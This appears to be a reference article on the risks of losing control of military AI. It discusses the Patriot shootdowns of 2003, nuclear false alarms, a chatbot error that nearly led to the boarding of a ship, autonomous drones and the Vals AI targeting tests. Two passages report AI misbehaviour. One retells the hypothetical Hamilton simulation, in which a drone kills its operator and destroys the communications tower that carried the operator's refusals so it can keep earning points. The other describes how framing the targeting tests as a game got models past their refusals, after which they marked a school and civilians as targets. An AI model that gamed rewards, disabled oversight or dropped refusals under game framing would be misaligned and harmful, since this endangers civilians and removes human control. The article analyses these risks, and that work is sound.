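# Are military systems the worst place to lose control of AI? Lethal force, hostile opponents and escalation

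## The argument and the terms it uses

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI), and the simpler automation that came before it, to track incoming missiles, steer drones, sift intelligence, propose targets and plan operations. Air-defence systems that can fire without a person approving each shot have existed since at least the 1980s, because incoming missiles leave people too little time to react. Armed forces also use newer software to help decide whom to attack.

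AI safety is the field that studies how AI systems come to act against the intentions of the people who run them. One argument in the field is that such failures do the most harm in the military. Weapons are clearly dangerous, but software also runs power grids, hospitals and banks, and the argument succeeds only if failures there do less harm by some stated measure.

Three premises support the claim that military systems are the worst place to lose control of AI. There are few steps between a military system's output and lethal force. Opponents work to make the system err. And a foreign government can mistake a failure for an attack and respond to it.

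Some systems have a shorter path to harm than others. A missile battery in automatic mode needs no further step, while a program that summarises intelligence reports does harm only if several people believe it and act. The plainest difference from civilian life is the presence of opponents. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, led the team behind the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), he observes that everyone who works at a nuclear power plant wants it to run safely, whereas a military system exists because there is an adversary. This difference is one of degree, since criminals and hostile states attack banks and hospitals too.

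*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the danger of misreading with the example of an autonomous system that patrols a tense border, mistakes warning shots for an attack, and returns fire or advises its operators to do so. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Scharre argued that a soldier can follow an order as loose as "defend yourself" without starting a war, and doubted that an AI system would understand the consequences in the same way. He added that stock exchanges can halt trading when prices move too violently, but that war has no equivalent. The opposing evidence is a record of accidents and false alarms after which governments held back.

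Two conditions would make losing control of military AI more harmful. First, military errors come to light late. Sullivan (2026), in *Military AI as ‘Abnormal’ Technology*, points out that secrecy and the confusion of battle hide the errors of military software, whereas a judge notices when a chatbot invents legal citations. Second, armies at war relax the safeguards they keep in peacetime. The harm is limited, however, because weapons run out of ammunition and fuel even if nobody has noticed the fault.

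### Control failures, autonomous weapons and people in the loop

A control failure occurs when an AI or automated system does something its operators did not intend and nothing stops it in time. The cause may be a malfunction, deception by an opponent or the system's own goals. This wide definition is close to what Scharre calls a loss of effective control.

Others define the term much more narrowly. The International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment, reserves "loss of control" for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the safety organisation Apollo Research, compared that definition with several others and found no agreement. It found that US defence documents alone applied the phrase to an enemy's seizure of a nuclear weapon, to stolen information and to mishaps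 in air combat.

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control broadly, as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They conclude that people can lose some of it to AI that falls far short of superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human ability). They also hold that control has levels, so losing it at a lower level need not mean losing it at a higher one. An army can lose control of one missile battery and still control its campaign. But this definition covers both a faulty radar program and a language model with hidden aims, and evidence about one is weak evidence about the other.

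An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Simmons-Edler and colleagues report that the United States has submitted much the same definition to the United Nations, and that critics find it too broad because it could include naval mines and heat-seeking missiles. The definition covers the Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition from the late 1980s that circles over an area until it detects a radar, then dives into the radar.

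A decision-support system analyses intelligence, proposes targets or ranks options, while people formally decide. Israel's Lavender and the US Project Maven are examples. Simmons-Edler and colleagues want regulators to treat AI that advises on lethal force with the same care as AI that applies it, because a system can shape a decision without carrying it out. They add that some loitering munitions switch during a mission between requiring human approval and acting without it, so a fixed label for the weapon is unreliable.

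The human role is usually described in terms of a control loop. With a person in the loop, the machine performs a task, then waits for approval. With a person on the loop, it carries on unless someone halts it. With the person out of the loop, nobody can observe the machine and intervene in time. Scharre warns that a person's formal role can be misleading. For example, a steering wheel in a self-driving car gives an inattentive passenger at motorway speed only "the illusion of control". Having a person in the loop also does not prevent every error. People were in the loop when US Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. Scharre still sees value in having a person there, because someone who sees the first error can prevent later ones.

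### Coupling

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the theory behind much of this after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, and published it in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that when a system is both complex and tightly coupled, a major accident becomes more likely as time passes, whatever precautions the operators take. Complexity, as the US health-research agency AHRQ summarizes it, means that no single operator can immediately foresee what an action will do. Tight coupling means that a process must finish within a certain time once it has begun.

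Three Mile Island shows how the two combine. In Scharre's retelling, moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, so their water could not get through, and a repair tag hid the light that would have revealed the problem. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened to let off steam but stuck open, and its indicator failed. All this took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to discover that the relief valve was stuck open. Nobody died, but the cleanup cost a billion dollars.

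A system is tightly coupled, as the term is used here, when few steps and little time separate its output from an effect that nobody can undo. Perrow wrote about links between the parts of a system, but for weapons it is more useful to look at the link between the system and the world. A missile battery in automatic mode is tightly coupled, while a target list that three officers must review is loosely coupled if they really review it.

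Perrow's theory has limits as evidence. It predicts that accidents will happen but not how often, and Scharre concedes that engineers often cannot estimate the rate in advance. Some safety engineers accept Perrow's account of the difficulties but reject his pessimism about overcoming them. His main example is civilian, and AHRQ classes hospitals as tightly coupled too, so tight coupling alone cannot make the military the worst place for a failure.

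### A formula for the bookkeeping

Scharre gives the name "damage potential" to the harm an autonomous system could do before a person corrects it. For a weapon it depends on how dangerous each action is, how fast the weapon acts, how long correction takes, how much ammunition it carries and how far it can travel. The formula below arranges most of these quantities and adds escalation, a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict. It is this reference's own device, with no published model behind it, and it serves to keep the parts of the argument apart:

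expected harm = p × [min(r × T, M) × h + q × E]

The term min(r × T, M) is the smaller of the number of wrong actions the system would take before something stops it and the number it is physically able to take. Multiplying this by h gives the direct harm. The term q × E is the harm from escalation, weighted by its probability. An invented example compares an armed drone that flies one mission a day with software that sets drug doses across a group of hospitals.

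| Symbol | Meaning | Armed drone | Dosing software |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | chance of a failure, per day | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| r | wrong actions per minute | 2 | 1 |
| T | intervention time, in minutes | 10 | 1,440 (one day) |
| M | physical limit on actions | 4 missiles | none |
| h | deaths per wrong action | 5 | 0.05 |
| q | chance that the failure sets off escalation | 0.01 | 0 |
| E | deaths from that escalation | 10,000 | 0 |

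The drone would make 20 wrong attacks in ten minutes, but it carries only four missiles, so the direct harm is 4 × 5 = 20 deaths. Escalation adds 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 expected deaths. Multiplying the total of 120 by the 0.001 daily chance of failure gives 0.12 expected deaths a day. The dosing software would give 1,440 wrong doses and kill 72 people, which at the same chance of failure is 0.072 expected deaths a day.

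Counting only direct harm, the hospital software is worse, by 72 deaths to 20, because it can keep making dosing errors after the drone has run out of missiles. Including escalation makes the drone worse if q, the chance of escalation, is 0.01. If q is 0.005, however, the drone's figure falls to 70 and the hospital software is worse again. The comparison therefore depends on q, which is also the hardest number to observe. Operators who stop the drone after three minutes instead of ten prevent no direct deaths, because it fires its last missile after two.

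Each part of the argument affects particular variables. A short path to lethal force raises r and h. Hostile opponents raise p, and failures that look like attacks raise q. Late discovery lengthens T, and relaxed safeguards can both raise p and lengthen T. Ammunition, fuel, range and permitted areas determine M.

The arithmetic covers only one unit, but a common-mode failure appears in many units at once because they share software, data or parts. Scharre stresses that identical machines can all make the same mistake together, which thousands of people will hardly ever do. For a fleet, r and M grow with the number of units affected, so a fault in 50 of the drones above would kill 1,000 people before any escalation. The quantities also depend on one another, because an opponent who causes an error on purpose (an induced error) will choose the moment when it does most damage. Finally, an average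 treats a rare catastrophe and a steady run of small accidents as equal if their totals match, which few governments would accept.

### Three meanings of "worst"

The worst place to lose control of AI can mean the place where this is most likely to happen, where it would do the most harm, or where it would be hardest to reverse. People who argue about military AI often switch between these meanings, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to the others.

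In the formula, p is the likelihood and everything inside the square brackets is the harm. Stix and colleagues distinguish the two, saying that malfunctions are not necessarily more frequent in the settings they consider most dangerous, but that the consequences are likely to be more severe. The only parts of the military argument that would raise the likelihood are opponents and relaxed safeguards, and careful testing before deployment would tend to lower it.

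Reversibility has no symbol of its own. Stix and colleagues have a similar scale called persistence, which combines how hard it is to prevent further unintended actions by the AI system with how hard it is to interrupt the harm already under way. However, they used the same estimate of economic damage for persistence as for severity, so their chart cannot show how the two differ in practice. A missile that hits the wrong aircraft does all its damage in seconds, and nobody can undo it. A corrupted payment ledger may spread errors for days, but a backup may then restore it.

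### Who makes the argument, and on what evidence

Scharre's version of the argument is the most detailed on weapons, but its comparison is too narrow to support the argument. He compares autonomous weapons with semi-autonomous ones, which keep a person in the loop, and assumes that both work properly under most conditions. He concludes that removing the person increases the damage a weapon can do before anyone stops it. This is a strong reason to keep a person in the loop, but it doesn't show whether losing control of weapons is worse than losing control of power grids. Scharre was also writing in 2016, when he could still say that autonomous weapons generally did not exist.

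Stix and colleagues compare sectors under the heading of "high-stakes deployment contexts". These are settings where a malfunction would have severe effects and where complexity and short response times make it likely to cascade, a criterion they take from Perrow. Their initial, unranked list consists of critical national infrastructure, the military, and AI research and development. They also distinguish between uses within a sector. An AI system that transcribes archive documents for an army is in a military environment but not a high-stakes context, while one that helps select targets is in both. The list rests partly on a review of 130 works, in which they found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, only 12 of them concrete enough to estimate their economic cost. Two of the 12 involve AI in military use and two involve critical infrastructure. Since these scenarios are imagined, the count reflects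 what researchers worry about and is weak evidence of how often systems fail.

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, consider war itself as a cause of losing control of AI. They study conflicts other than direct wars between great powers, such as civil and proxy wars, and suggest that these could push armies to deploy poorly controlled AI in haste, lead weakened states to hand it more authority, and make its failures harder to detect and contain. They also offer a counterargument to each: commanders value predictable weapons, AI may assist officials without replacing them, and better monitoring may expose failures sooner. All three effects also depend on the parties to these conflicts obtaining highly capable AI. Kempkey and colleagues call this the most speculative of their three hypotheses and give no numbers for it, because the evidence is too weak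 to support precise estimates. The same is true of any values entered in the formula above.

A vivid example can easily be mistaken for evidence, as happened with a story from 2023. At a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London that May, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who led AI testing and operations for the US Air Force, described a simulated drone with orders to destroy air-defence missile sites. It earned points for each site, but a human operator sometimes refused permission to strike. According to the published summary of his talk, the drone "killed" the operator because the refusals kept it from earning points. After its trainers penalised it for this, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders. News outlets around the world reported the account as a test result. The Air Force denied having run any such simulation, and Hamilton then said that he had misspoken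 and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military, though he still considered the outcome plausible. The story is therefore a hypothesis about how control might fail rather than an observed failure.

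## From a machine's output to the use of force

The failures on record are simpler than the one in Hamilton's story. Software misidentifies a ship's cargo or classifies an aircraft as a missile, and the result depends on who can still step in. Armed forces differ widely in how closely they tie automation to the firing of a weapon. The table compares four arrangements by who can stop an action, how much time they have and what they can see. The times are approximate because they vary with the threat and local orders.

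| Arrangement | Who can still stop the action | Time | What they can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes an intelligence summary | The analyst, later readers and the commander who acts on it | Hours or days | The summary, and the evidence behind it if they ask |
| AI proposes a target | The reviewing officer and whoever approves the strike | Minutes to hours, sometimes seconds | Images, coordinates and the system's ranking |
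| A weapon guides itself in the final approach | The operator, as long as a radio link exists | Seconds, or none without a link | Video from the weapon, or nothing |
| A battery fires automatically in defence | The crew supervising it | Seconds to about a minute | Symbols on a radar screen |

### A chatbot's answer in an intelligence report

Earlier in 2026, during the war with Iran, US forces prepared to board a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East because of incorrect intelligence that it was carrying components for nuclear weapons. CNN revealed the episode on 18 September, relying on four unnamed sources. US Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

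Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, describes how an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence relating to the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and produced the false conclusion about nuclear components. The analyst then used AI again to turn that conclusion into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. Commanders began to prepare an interception. Aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were getting ready to board when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, found the chatbot's mistake and called off the operation.

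The second use of AI caused much of the harm. The analyst knew that the claim came from a chatbot, but the commanders with the authority to order a boarding received it in a familiar format that made it look like ordinary intelligence work.

Loose coupling helped here, because getting aircraft and boarding teams into position takes time, and someone used that time to check. It is unclear whether procedure required the check or one official happened to be curious, so the near miss may reflect luck rather than working safeguards. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that, according to CNN's sources, similar errors had happened before and the US services have no standard joint guidelines for catching them. One anonymous source said the episode "almost started a war", which is a guess about how China would have reacted.

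### Proposed targets and the Vals AI tests

The Pentagon's Maven system compares open and secret sources to identify potential targets, matches munitions to them and assesses the damage after a strike, according to Defense One (2026). An officer reviews each recommendation and either authorises a strike or passes it up for further approval, according to Vision of Humanity's *How AI Is Rewriting the Rules of Modern Warfare*. A mistaken recommendation therefore can't lead to a strike unless at least one person approves it, but that person starts from evidence the software has selected.

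In November 2026, Vals AI, a San Francisco company that evaluates AI models, published a test of how often general-purpose models propose the wrong target. It gave 14 models three tasks, which CNews' *ИИ-модели OpenAI, Anthropic и Google при тестировании наводили дроны на скорую* (2026) describes. In the first, the models marked military targets in computer-generated drone footage. In the second, they said whether an image showed people, and if they said yes, they received a picture of the same place after an air strike. In the third, they looked for military targets in real satellite photographs of Minab in Iran, where a US strike in February had hit a primary school beside a military compound.

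Albeu's *Sistemet e inteligjencës artificiale do të godisnin shkollat, mjekët ndihmës dhe civilët* explains that the drone footage came from a virtual battlefield set in eastern Ukraine, with nearly 200 camera positions. NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 marked at least one target in 71% of responses to plain requests, and that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, did so in 79%. These percentages measure willingness, not error, because correctly boxing an armoured vehicle counts the same as boxing a child. The errors appear in individual scenes, where Opus 5.5 drew boxes around ambulances, medical staff and, in one scene, 14 separate civilians, and several models marked surrendering soldiers.

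The error rate is clearer for the school, which Opus 5.5 marked as a target in 22 of 32 trials (69%), according to Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială ar putea încurca civilii cu țintele militare*. With so few trials, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 51% to 82%. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* reports that Vals counted a mark if a point fell inside the school's outline or a box covered the building. The count could therefore include boxes drawn carelessly around the neighbouring compound, though these would still be errors if someone fired at what they contained.

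OpenAI's three models never marked the school when asked plainly, but CNews reports that they mostly refused or returned empty lists. When the researchers described the task as a game, the same models marked the school in 28% to 41% of trials, an error their refusals had hidden. In the drone scenes, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra marked at least one target in 6% of responses without the game description and 92% with it. An army would want a version that does not refuse, and its error rate would be closer to the rate in the game trials than to zero.

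The second task tested whether models would stop once they saw the results. Most carried on after seeing the dead. Opus 5.5 and Astra refused after several steps, but continued to the end when told the task was a game. Vals reported that no automated filter blocked any request.

These results have limited bearing on real targeting. Vals tested commercial models, not the versions companies might supply to armed forces. UA.News' *Vals startup finds AI can be induced to label civilians as targets* adds that commercial models respond too slowly and need too much computing power to steer most drones in real time. Vals saw a more immediate risk that people would use them to label combat video in bulk and train smaller targeting systems on the labels. An Anthropic spokesperson told Bloomberg that the tests assessed image recognition, not competence in any real operation, according to NDTV's *AI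 Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*. Anthropic also said that the most advanced AI is not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) had already proposed measures that separate a model's willingness to harm civilians from its errors. Drinkall had older models direct simulated conflicts and recorded how often they attacked civilian targets and how many civilian casualties they would tolerate. Comparable figures for human analysts with the same photographs would be even more useful, because an army deciding whether to use such a model needs to know whether the model makes more errors than the army's own staff.

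### A drone that nobody could recall

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing attack drone, killed three civilians near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. People chose the petrol station as the target and launched the drone towards it, while onboard software trained to recognise objects such as propane tanks chose the exact point to hit. The drone failed to clear a block of flats on the way, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*.

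Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises the New York Times investigation behind these accounts, reports that the drones carried cameras but had no antennas for contact with an operator. About six flew together, and none transmitted a radio signal. The launch was therefore the last human decision, because nobody could have called the drones back. A crew can override an automatic air-defence battery, so in this respect a drone without a radio is more tightly coupled than the battery, though its single warhead limits the harm.

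The drone hit a wall on the way to its target, so the software's choice of target did not kill these people, although most headlines attributed the deaths to autonomous targeting. A drone flying on a fixed course could have done the same. If everything had worked, the drone would have struck propane tanks at a petrol station, which might well have killed more people, and those who picked the station would have been responsible. The case is good evidence that armed forces now use weapons nobody can recall, but it is weak evidence about how often such weapons select the wrong targets.

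The evidence also comes largely from one side in the war, since Ukrainian officials and forensic experts supplied the findings. Reporters photographed two similar drones, but the article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a person in the loop. Ukraine may have done so earlier, as Tom's Hardware reports that Ukrainian quadcopters killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes a Ukrainian drone developer's claim of a test in which drones had full authority to select and kill, but Kyiv has not confirmed it and officially fields no such systems.

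Machine vision more often has a smaller role. An operator picks a target on a video screen, and the drone locks onto it for the final approach. Meduza says this is the only way either side has used machine vision at scale. The operator has the best information when choosing the target, and then only seconds to notice that, say, a civilian has walked into view.

### Patriot batteries in 2003

Air-defence crews have faced this problem for longer. The Patriot is an American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries destroyed a British Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen in all.

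The British Ministry of Defence published its inquiry into the first case in 2004. The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when the battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The computer's criteria covered many such missiles from around the world, so they were looser than criteria based on Iraq's actual weapons would have been. The battery sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically but received no answer, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked a full picture of the air traffic around them.

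The crew had about a minute to decide. They had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and they fired. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. A person approved this launch but had little evidence independent of the computer's classification.

The operating mode mattered more in the second case. In Scharre's account, the Patriot system displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the launchers from standby to ready, without knowing that the system needed no further human action to fire. The battery was in automatic mode, so it launched two missiles once the launchers were ready, although nobody had given an order to fire.

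A 2005 report on Patriot's performance by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the system's operation was largely automatic, which suited a heavy missile attack, and that crews had learned to trust the software. But in the war, Patriot batteries engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. With dozens of batteries tracking so many flights, even a very unlikely fault would eventually bring down a friendly aircraft. The board recommended giving operators more control.

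### Cars, markets and power grids

A minute is a long time by civilian standards. A self-driving car may have a second or two to avoid a pedestrian, and trading software acts in thousandths of a second. On 1 August 2012 a faulty program at the US broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market over about 45 minutes, which cost the firm more than 460 million dollars.

Power grids are a harder comparison for the argument that military systems are the worst place to lose control of AI. In August 2003, the alarm software at an Ohio utility failed without operators noticing, power lines sagged into trees, and the failures spread until about 50 million people in the United States and Canada had lost power. The final cascade took minutes. Anderson and Bell (2012) estimated that the blackout caused about 90 additional deaths in New York City, whereas the two Patriot errors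 that year killed three people.

Neither speed nor the chance of killing people, then, distinguishes weapons from civilian systems, though experience may to some extent. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* points out that the robotaxi company Waymo spent years collecting driving data and testing its cars, which still work only in carefully mapped places, and that nobody has prepared autonomous weapons in the same way. Cummings (2026), in *What Self-Driving Car Operations Can Teach Us About Incorporating AI*, adds that US regulators require companies to report crashes of autonomous vehicles on public roads. This difference in experience is a reason to expect more failures from weapons, but not more serious ones.

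### Working perfectly on the wrong target

One proposed difference is that a weapon can kill the wrong people even when it works perfectly. Civilian machines mostly kill when a part breaks or they misjudge their surroundings. A self-driving car with the wrong address still delivers its passenger safely, but a missile with the wrong target kills the people there, because its designers have made the rest of the system as lethal as they can.

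The two machines also need different information. A car doesn't have to distinguish a cyclist from a cardboard box, since braking is usually acceptable for both. A weapon has no cautious response that also completes its task. It has to distinguish a soldier from a paramedic, and a soldier who is fighting from one who is surrendering. The law protects the one surrendering, even if only his posture has changed. In the Vals tests, several models failed to distinguish surrendering soldiers from fighting ones.

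Weapons are not the only systems that can kill someone by mistake while working correctly. An infusion pump that delivers exactly the dose on its screen can kill if the dose was meant for another patient, and so can a surgeon who performs a flawless operation on the wrong person. But a weapon's errors kill more often, because lethal force is its normal output and a hospital's output is lethal only in exceptional cases.

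A paper from Harvard's Belfer Center suggests that AI could also lower the rate of misidentified targets through better recognition. It describes systems that look for civilians or protected symbols and pause an attack when they find them. This safeguard depends on accurate recognition, however, and the Vals tests give some reason to doubt that general-purpose models would recognise an ambulance reliably.

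### No safe state

Engineers use the term safe state for a condition a system can fall back to without danger. A train can brake, and a broker can disconnect its trading software. A missile-defence battery has no equivalent while missiles are on their way, because a crew that switches it off to protect friendly aircraft leaves the people below undefended. Deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons on warning of an attack poses the same dilemma with far higher stakes.

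A calculation with invented numbers shows how this favours firing. Suppose that an incoming missile would kill 20 people and a friendly aircraft carries two. If P is the probability that an object on the radar is a missile, and the battery always hits, then firing saves lives on average when

P × 20 > (1 − P) × 2

This holds whenever P is greater than 1/11, or about 9%. A crew that follows the rule will sometimes fire at objects that are probably friendly, and will be right to do so given these numbers. The rule would therefore cause some shootdowns even if the software had no faults.

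The figures from 2003 support holding fire instead. With nine missiles and 41,000 friendly sorties, the odds that an object picked at random was a missile were roughly 1 to 4,600. The rule requires odds of at least 1 to 10, so the radar evidence would have to be about 460 times as likely to come from a missile as from an aircraft to justify firing. In practice the evidence had to be stronger still, because one flight could pass several batteries and each could misidentify it. Even a system without a safe state can have a safer setting, and for most hours of that war the safer setting was to hold fire until a person had checked.

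Civilian systems can lack a safe state too. Nobody can safely switch off an airliner's flight controls in mid-air or a ventilator while a patient depends on it. Even pulling a car over can cause harm. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a woman whom another car had knocked into its path. It stopped, then tried to pull over, as its programming required after a collision, and dragged the woman about six metres while she was underneath it.

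Many military systems, however, have a safe state. Officers can put aside a target list, and an army can decide not to launch an attack drone, usually losing only an opportunity. The argument that a system cannot be safely switched off is strongest for missile defence and similar systems, where waiting leads to deaths within minutes. Even there, it shows why failures are hard to prevent by switching the system off, not that each failure is deadlier than one in a hospital.

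### Approval under time pressure

Most military AI never controls a weapon. CBS News reported that language models were not flying aircraft or firing missiles in the war with Iran. A source familiar with the military use of Claude told the broadcaster that Claude mainly sifted intelligence reports and that people still ran the targeting process. If so, most errors would have to get past at least one person before they hurt anyone, as the error about the Chinese ship nearly did. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) describes a more direct role, in which language models identified and prioritised targets in Iran. It argues that armed forces need to test decision-support systems under the conditions of actual use, and that adoption has outpaced such testing.

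The protection depends on what the approving person does. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a computer's recommendation too much. MIT Technology Review's *Inside the messy ethics of making war with machines* (2023) describes a hypothetical soldier whose gunsight draws a red box around a figure in a window. He cannot see clearly, but in his experience the device notices things he misses, so he prepares to fire. He formally makes the decision, but almost all his evidence comes from the machine. The Tornado inquiry found the same problem in a real crew, who had been trained to trust their system. In the Minab school case, Bloomberg reported that some US personnel had relied too heavily on Maven, though Palantir, which makes the software, said there was no evidence that it was at fault.

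Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, thinks the debate about oversight distracts from a more basic problem, which is that generative models are too inaccurate for targeting in any role. She says their accuracy is often around 50%. Accuracy varies widely with the question and the model, so that figure cannot hold for every task. But inaccuracy does weaken the case for human approval, because reviewers have more work to do when the proposals are less accurate, and armies adopt these systems largely to save that work.

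A higher volume of targets makes this worse. CBS News reported that AI had cut the time needed for operations from days to hours. Suppose that analysts used to propose 50 targets a day and got 10% wrong, leaving reviewers five errors to catch. If software proposes 500 a day and gets 5% wrong, there are 25 errors. Although the error rate has halved, the same reviewers now have five times as many errors to find and a tenth of the time for each target.

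The best-known account of such a process concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that marked suspected militants in Gaza. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972, citing six unnamed intelligence officers, reported that some reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that the target was a man, although they knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants and said that analysts examined each target independently. If the officers' account is right, those reviewers had less time than the Patriot crew, although they faced no incoming missile.

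## Nuclear warning and command

A president warned that nuclear missiles are on their way has several minutes to decide how to respond. The warning comes from satellites, radars and the computers that process their signals, and the president has no independent way to check it. An error in those systems can therefore reach the one person who can order a nuclear strike.

### From satellite to launch order

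After a series of false alarms, US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) described the American warning chain in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. Infrared satellites detected the heat of a missile's engine shortly after launch. Ground radars then tracked the missile itself, several minutes later if it came from the Soviet Union. The two kinds of sensor relied on different physical effects, so something that fooled one was unlikely to fool the other. Computers at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air-defence command in Colorado, analysed the signals and sent the result to the Pentagon, its backup command post and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles.

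Duty officers at these posts assess the data together in a missile display conference. If the threat looks possible, they call a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior officers and starts precautions to help forces survive an attack. Only a missile attack conference includes the president. Between January 1979 and June 1980, officers held 147 missile display conferences about possible threats to North America, roughly one every four days. They held four threat assessment conferences in the same period and had never held a missile attack conference.

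To retaliate, a president would confirm his identity with a code. The Pentagon would then send an encrypted order to the launch crews, who would check it and fire. Crews can turn a bomber around, but nobody can recall a ballistic missile. The chain therefore goes from loosely to tightly coupled once the president decides.

A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, puts satellite warning time at 25 to 30 minutes. Most of that time goes to assessing the data, briefing the president and sending the order. Robert Gates, who later ran the CIA and the Pentagon, wrote that a president in the late 1970s had three to seven minutes to decide.

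Missiles launched from a submarine near the coast leave less time. In the 1960s, American radars could give three to seven minutes' warning of them. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* describes a false report of a submarine-launched missile off Oregon, which reached William Odom, a White House military aide. Odom told his superior that the report had made him wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes.

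These times matter most for launch on warning, which means firing missiles after sensors report an attack but before the enemy's warheads land. A country might do this because its missiles in fixed silos may not survive long enough to be fired later. But no explosion has yet confirmed the attack, so the decision depends entirely on sensors and the people who interpret them. Bruce Blair, a former US missile officer, argued that American planners weakened their safeguards when they added such an option to their war plans in the late 1970s. Launch on warning is still only an option, however, and a country whose submarines would survive a first strike can wait.

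### Four false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon falsely showed a massive Soviet missile attack. NORAD sent up ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* gives the usual explanation, that a technician had loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive calls this a distortion. By its account, software simulating an attack for a computer test somehow entered the live warning display, and NORAD could not reproduce the fault.

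Officers realised the mistake when they found that the satellites and radars had detected nothing, which took about six minutes according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests, but the request failed for lack of money. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, puts the cost of the separate test centre built afterwards at $16 million.

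The next false alarm came from a failed chip worth 46 cents. At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, SAC's screen showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and 18 seconds later it showed many more. SAC's duty officer ordered bomber crews to start their engines. The chip was in the equipment that prepared NORAD's messages to the other command posts. NORAD tested the lines by constantly sending messages in the format of a real attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles. When the chip failed, it replaced some of the zeros with twos.

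NORAD's officers had no screen showing what their own system was sending. But officers at the various posts concluded within minutes that the data were false. Hart and Goldwater list three reasons: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not fit any pattern an attack would produce, and different posts were receiving different numbers. Even so, the episode lasted about half an hour, according to a declassified NORAD chronology. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat. Three days later, engineers ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault. The false data returned, and bomber crews started their engines again.

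On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that several American Minuteman missiles were on their way. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov received the warnings at a station near Moscow and reported a malfunction to his superiors (UPI, 2019). He later explained that he distrusted the new system and did not expect the United States to start a war with only five missiles. He recalled that he could not be sure until 23 minutes had passed, by which time real missiles would have arrived. Investigators traced the alarm to sunlight reflected from high clouds, which the satellites had registered as missile exhaust.

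On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket from northern Norway to study the northern lights, and Russian radar operators saw a flight path resembling that of a missile from a US submarine. Norway had notified Russia weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crew. Within minutes, the rocket's path showed that it was not heading for Russia. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that during the alarm he had used his nuclear briefcase, which connects the president to military commanders, for the first time. Accounts differ on how seriously Russian leaders took the warning.

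The four false alarms were caused by a simulation, a broken chip, sunlight and a missing message, so no single repair would have prevented them all. Engineers fixed the causes they found, but the GAO reported in 1985 that NORAD's false events had not stopped.

### How likely an attack is, given an alarm

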